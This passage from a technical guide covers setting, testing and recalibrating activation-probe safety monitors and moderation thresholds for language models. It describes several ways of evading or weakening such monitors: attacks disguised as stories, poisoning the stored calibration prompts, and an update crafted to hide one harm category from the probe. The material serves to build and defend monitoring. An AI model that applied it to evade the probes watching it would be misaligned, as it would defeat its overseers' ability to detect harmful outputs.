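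Changing the threshold seems to have barely helped the attention probe, which missed nearly as many long attacks under the final error weights as under the earlier ones. The threshold could have been lower for long inputs, though, since the probe flagged no harmless ones. A developer who can't retrain a probe could test a separate threshold for each range of input lengths.

### Building the test set

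The developer needs separate data for training the probe, choosing its thresholds and testing them. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 short attacks, and set aside 33,132 ordinary prompts and 918 short attacks for testing. They deliberately chose thresholds on ordinary prompts that had nothing to do with code, while the ordinary prompts for testing were all coding requests. This gives a more realistic estimate of how a threshold will perform on unfamiliar traffic than a random split of one dataset.

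Rows that share a source should all go into the same part of the data, so splitting by row isn't enough. This applies to messages from one conversation, rewordings of one request and examples from one template. The researchers built 2,147 long attacks but excluded 1,711 of them from the long test because they contained requests that also appeared in the short training data.

Developers must also not use the test data to make any other choice. The team trained 100 versions of each probe and chose among them using only the threshold data. Another version often did much better on the test data, but reporting that version would have made the probe look better than the evidence justified. Once a developer changes a threshold because of a test result, that test set is part of the data used to choose thresholds, and the next test needs new examples.

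Each category needs its own difficult permitted cases. For cyberattack help, these include questions about past breaches and requests to review code for weaknesses. For self-harm encouragement, they include people in distress asking for help, and for harassment, victims quoting the abuse they received. Matched pairs are a good way to write these cases. Some should be used to set the thresholds and others to test them.

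Results should be reported separately for each severity tier. If a probe misses 45 of 900 mild violations and 12 of 30 severe ones, its overall miss rate is 6%, but its miss rate for the severe tier is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 59%.

OpenAI's commercial moderation model shows a similar pattern. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category a score that averages precision over all levels of recall. The score is 0.832 for harassment but 0.637 for threatening harassment, and 0.841 for self-harm but 0.673 for self-harm instructions. This measure falls as violations become rarer, so the gaps may partly reflect how few severe examples the test had. The figures also date from September 2024, so a developer who relies on the model in late 2026 needs to test it again on newer data.

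Results by user group matter mainly for false positives. The same document warns that the model may be biased about demographic attributes. OpenAI reduced the bias by training on sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. A developer can use similar substitutions as a test by changing the group that permitted messages mention, or the dialect they are written in, and counting how many cross the threshold. This needs fewer examples than comparing separate samples, because everything else in the message stays the same.

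Testing more groups raises the chance that at least one wrongly appears to be below its limit. If a developer checks 20 groups at 95% confidence and each sits exactly at its limit, that chance is 64%. Requiring 99.75% confidence for each group keeps it below 5%. The upper bound on a group's rate after a clean test is then about 6/n, where n is the number of permitted exchanges tested, so showing a rate below 0.05% takes 12,000 permitted exchanges per group. This is unrealistic for small groups, and it is better to publish a wide interval for each than to merge them into an average.

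### A trial without enforcement

After these tests, the developer can run the probe on live traffic and record what it would have done without blocking or delaying anything. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way for a month. They had set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but those systems refused 0.07% and 0.04% of live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that a detector calibrated on curated harmless prompts may have a very different false positive rate with real users.

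A trial can put a ceiling on the false positive rate without any labels. If the system flags a share $q$ of all traffic and the base rate is $b$, the false positive rate is at most

$$\frac{q}{1-b}$$

because the ceiling treats every flag as a mistake. For a rare category this is almost the same as $q$. If the system would block 400 of a million exchanges, it would wrongly block at most about 0.04% of permitted ones. Reviewers can then read a sample of the flags to see how far below the ceiling the true rate is.

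When a new threshold or probe replaces an old one, reviewers need to read only the exchanges on which the two disagree, because the rest don't affect the comparison. Suppose that in a million exchanges the new probe alone flags 300 and the old one alone flags 200. If samples show that 30% of the first group and 10% of the second are violations, the new probe catches 90 violations that the old one misses, but misses 20 that the old one catches. Overall, it catches 70 more violations and raises 30 more false positives.

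The old safeguards should stay on during the trial. If a severe category has no existing safeguards, the developer may have to enforce a cautious threshold from the start and use the trial to relax it. Labels from flagged exchanges can't measure misses, so the trial also needs a sample of exchanges that scored below the pass threshold.

Some effects appear only once blocking begins. Users may rephrase refused requests, and attackers can learn which versions get through. It therefore makes sense to enforce the threshold on a small share of traffic first and compare that share with the rest.

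### When the monitored model changes

When the developer updates the monitored model, the same text produces different activations, and the old threshold may no longer mean what it did.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how false positive rates changed across 16 updates of public language models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then used the same probe and threshold on the updated model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

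Ranking accuracy changed little, by at most 0.0058 in any test. The two results are compatible because ranking accuracy does not depend on the threshold. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but many harmless prompts can cross the threshold. If harmless scores are normally distributed, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 1% false positive rate to 15%.

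The changes occurred in eight of the first nine tests and three of the last nine. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the tests can't show which kinds of update are safe.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) had also studied probes left unchanged after compression and fine-tuning, and judged them mainly by ranking. Shire and Kim compared a check based on its criteria with a simple estimate of the new false positive rate, calculated from the mean and spread of stored harmless prompts' scores. At layers where the rate had doubled or halved, the ranking check raised an alarm 2% of the time and the estimate 92% of the time. The estimate correctly raised no alarm in 90% of the remaining cases. A general test for any change in the scores caught even more of the damage but gave a false alarm in almost half of the harmless cases.

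A simple repair, which needed no new labels, was to score stored or new harmless prompts with the updated model and set the threshold at the top 1% of their scores. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. A more elaborate method, which maps the new model's activations back onto the old ones, preserved the ranking but often left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5.

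The stored prompts have to be trustworthy. With 1,000 of them, a 1% threshold sits at about the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push the threshold up to their level. In the experiments, poisoning 1% of the prompts this way left the probe flagging at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The developer should therefore restrict who can edit the set and review its highest-scoring prompts before every reset.

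Testing on harmless prompts also can't show whether a probe has become worse at detecting harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update and tried to hide one category of harm from the probe. The attack worked for one of three categories, in three of five runs. Neither the ranking check nor the estimated rate revealed it, but a set of labelled harmful prompts from all three categories did. A developer should keep labelled harmful prompts for every category and score them after each update.

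Buyers of moderation services have the same problem and less control over it. OpenAI's *Moderation* says the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, so custom rules based on category scores may need recalibration. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* gives the same warning and says the service's default threshold is the one that worked best on an internal test set. Kivlichan's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, which announced OpenAI's 2024 model, promised that scores would be much more consistent across future versions. Greater consistency should make threshold resets smaller, but some will still be necessary. OpenAI's documentation examples request the "latest" model, so an application that copies them could start receiving different scores without any change to its own code. These services use text and image classifiers, but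 users of a probe would need the same warning.

### Other reasons to recalibrate

| Change | What may go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the monitored model | Every score can shift | Rescore the stored permitted and violating sets, then reset or retrain |
| Policy edit that changes an action or cost | The threshold balances the wrong harms | Recalculate it from the new costs |
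| Policy edit that changes what counts as a violation | Old labels are wrong near the boundary | Relabel those cases, recalibrate, and retrain if errors stay high |
| New language, product or input length | The false positive rate changes | Label a sample of the new traffic |
| New second-stage model or prompt | The escalation band is too wide or too narrow | Measure its errors on escalated cases and recalculate the band |
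| New attacks | The miss rate rises | Collect and label them, test again, and retrain |

Model updates and policy edits have known dates, so the developer can require testing before release. Traffic can change at any time, so the developer also needs limits that trigger a check. For example, it can regularly sample enough permitted exchanges to produce about 20 flags at the intended rate, which means 2,000 exchanges for a rate of 1% or 40,000 for 0.05%. If 30 or more are flagged, the developer resets the threshold. Chance alone would produce that many flags about 2% of the time, while a real doubling of the rate would do so about 95% of the time. A fall to ten flags or fewer is also worth checking, because if scores have dropped for permitted content, they may have dropped for violations too.

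Each category needs its own limits. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a monitor tracking a single score can miss a change confined to one category. Its guarantee on false alarms also assumes that the order of exchanges doesn't matter, but the paper notes that real traffic arrives in sessions and bursts. For example, a popular prompt shared online could produce 30 flags in an hour. Counting each user or each distinct request once makes such alarms easier to interpret.

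Adaptive misuse is the hardest change to detect, because people who get past the probe trigger no flags. Kramár and colleagues simulated it by having Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as stories. They counted an attempt as successful only if the monitor let it through and the answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. Without the second condition, the count could include rewritten requests that got through only because they had become harmless.

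After an automated search for better instructions to the attacking model, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%. Letting the attacker learn from its failures over ten attempts worked no better than making ten separate attempts. Even so, persistence alone can be effective. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others. But the miss rate per attempt still understates what a determined user can achieve, so the test should also report how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of tries.

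Lowering the threshold is a weak response to new attacks, because it affects every permitted exchange with a similar score. It is usually better to retrain the probe on the attacks, then set a new threshold and test again on attacks that weren't in the training data. The developer can also look for accounts that send many versions of one request with scores just below the pass threshold.

### What to record about each threshold

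A threshold such as 3.26 is meaningless unless the reader knows the model, probe and data used to set it. The record below uses the self-harm category from the worked example, and its test results are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Category and policy version | Self-harm encouragement, policy version 7 |
| Model and probe | Exact versions, the layers read, and the rule for combining token scores |
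| Thresholds | Pass below a score of 1.36 (probability 0.033%), block above 3.26 (8.8%) |
| Costs, in false blocks | 100 for a miss, 0.01 for an escalation |
| Base rate | 1 in 2,000, with the date and method of the estimate |
| Second stage | Model and prompt version, 2% false positives, 10% misses |
| Data | Sources, dates and sizes of the sets used for training, choosing and testing |
| False blocks by the probe in testing | 11 of 20,000 permitted exchanges, or 0.03% to 0.10% |
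| Violations passed by the probe in testing | 20 of 400, or 3% to 8% |
| Weakest groups | Results for each tier, language and input length, including groups too small to judge |
| Reset limits | 30 flags in a sample expected to give 20, or any new model version |
| Responsibility | Who approved the costs, who can change the threshold, and the next review date |

Gao proposes a similar list for activation monitors and includes two items that are easy to leave out: the unit for counting false alarms, such as an exchange or a whole task, and when the system reads the probe's score relative to the action the probe is meant to prevent. A threshold tested on finished replies may behave differently when applied to replies still being written.

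The system should also log individual decisions. When Mistral's guardrail blocks a request, the response includes the moderation model's name and each category's threshold, score and outcome. The documentation marks this version of the guardrail as deprecated, which is a good reason to log the model's name with the threshold.

Logging the scores of a random sample of passed exchanges is just as useful, because the developer can then estimate how many more exchanges a lower threshold would have flagged. These scores are no longer useful once the monitored model changes. To compare thresholds across an update, the developer needs the text of the exchanges, so the record should also state which exchanges the company may keep and for how long.
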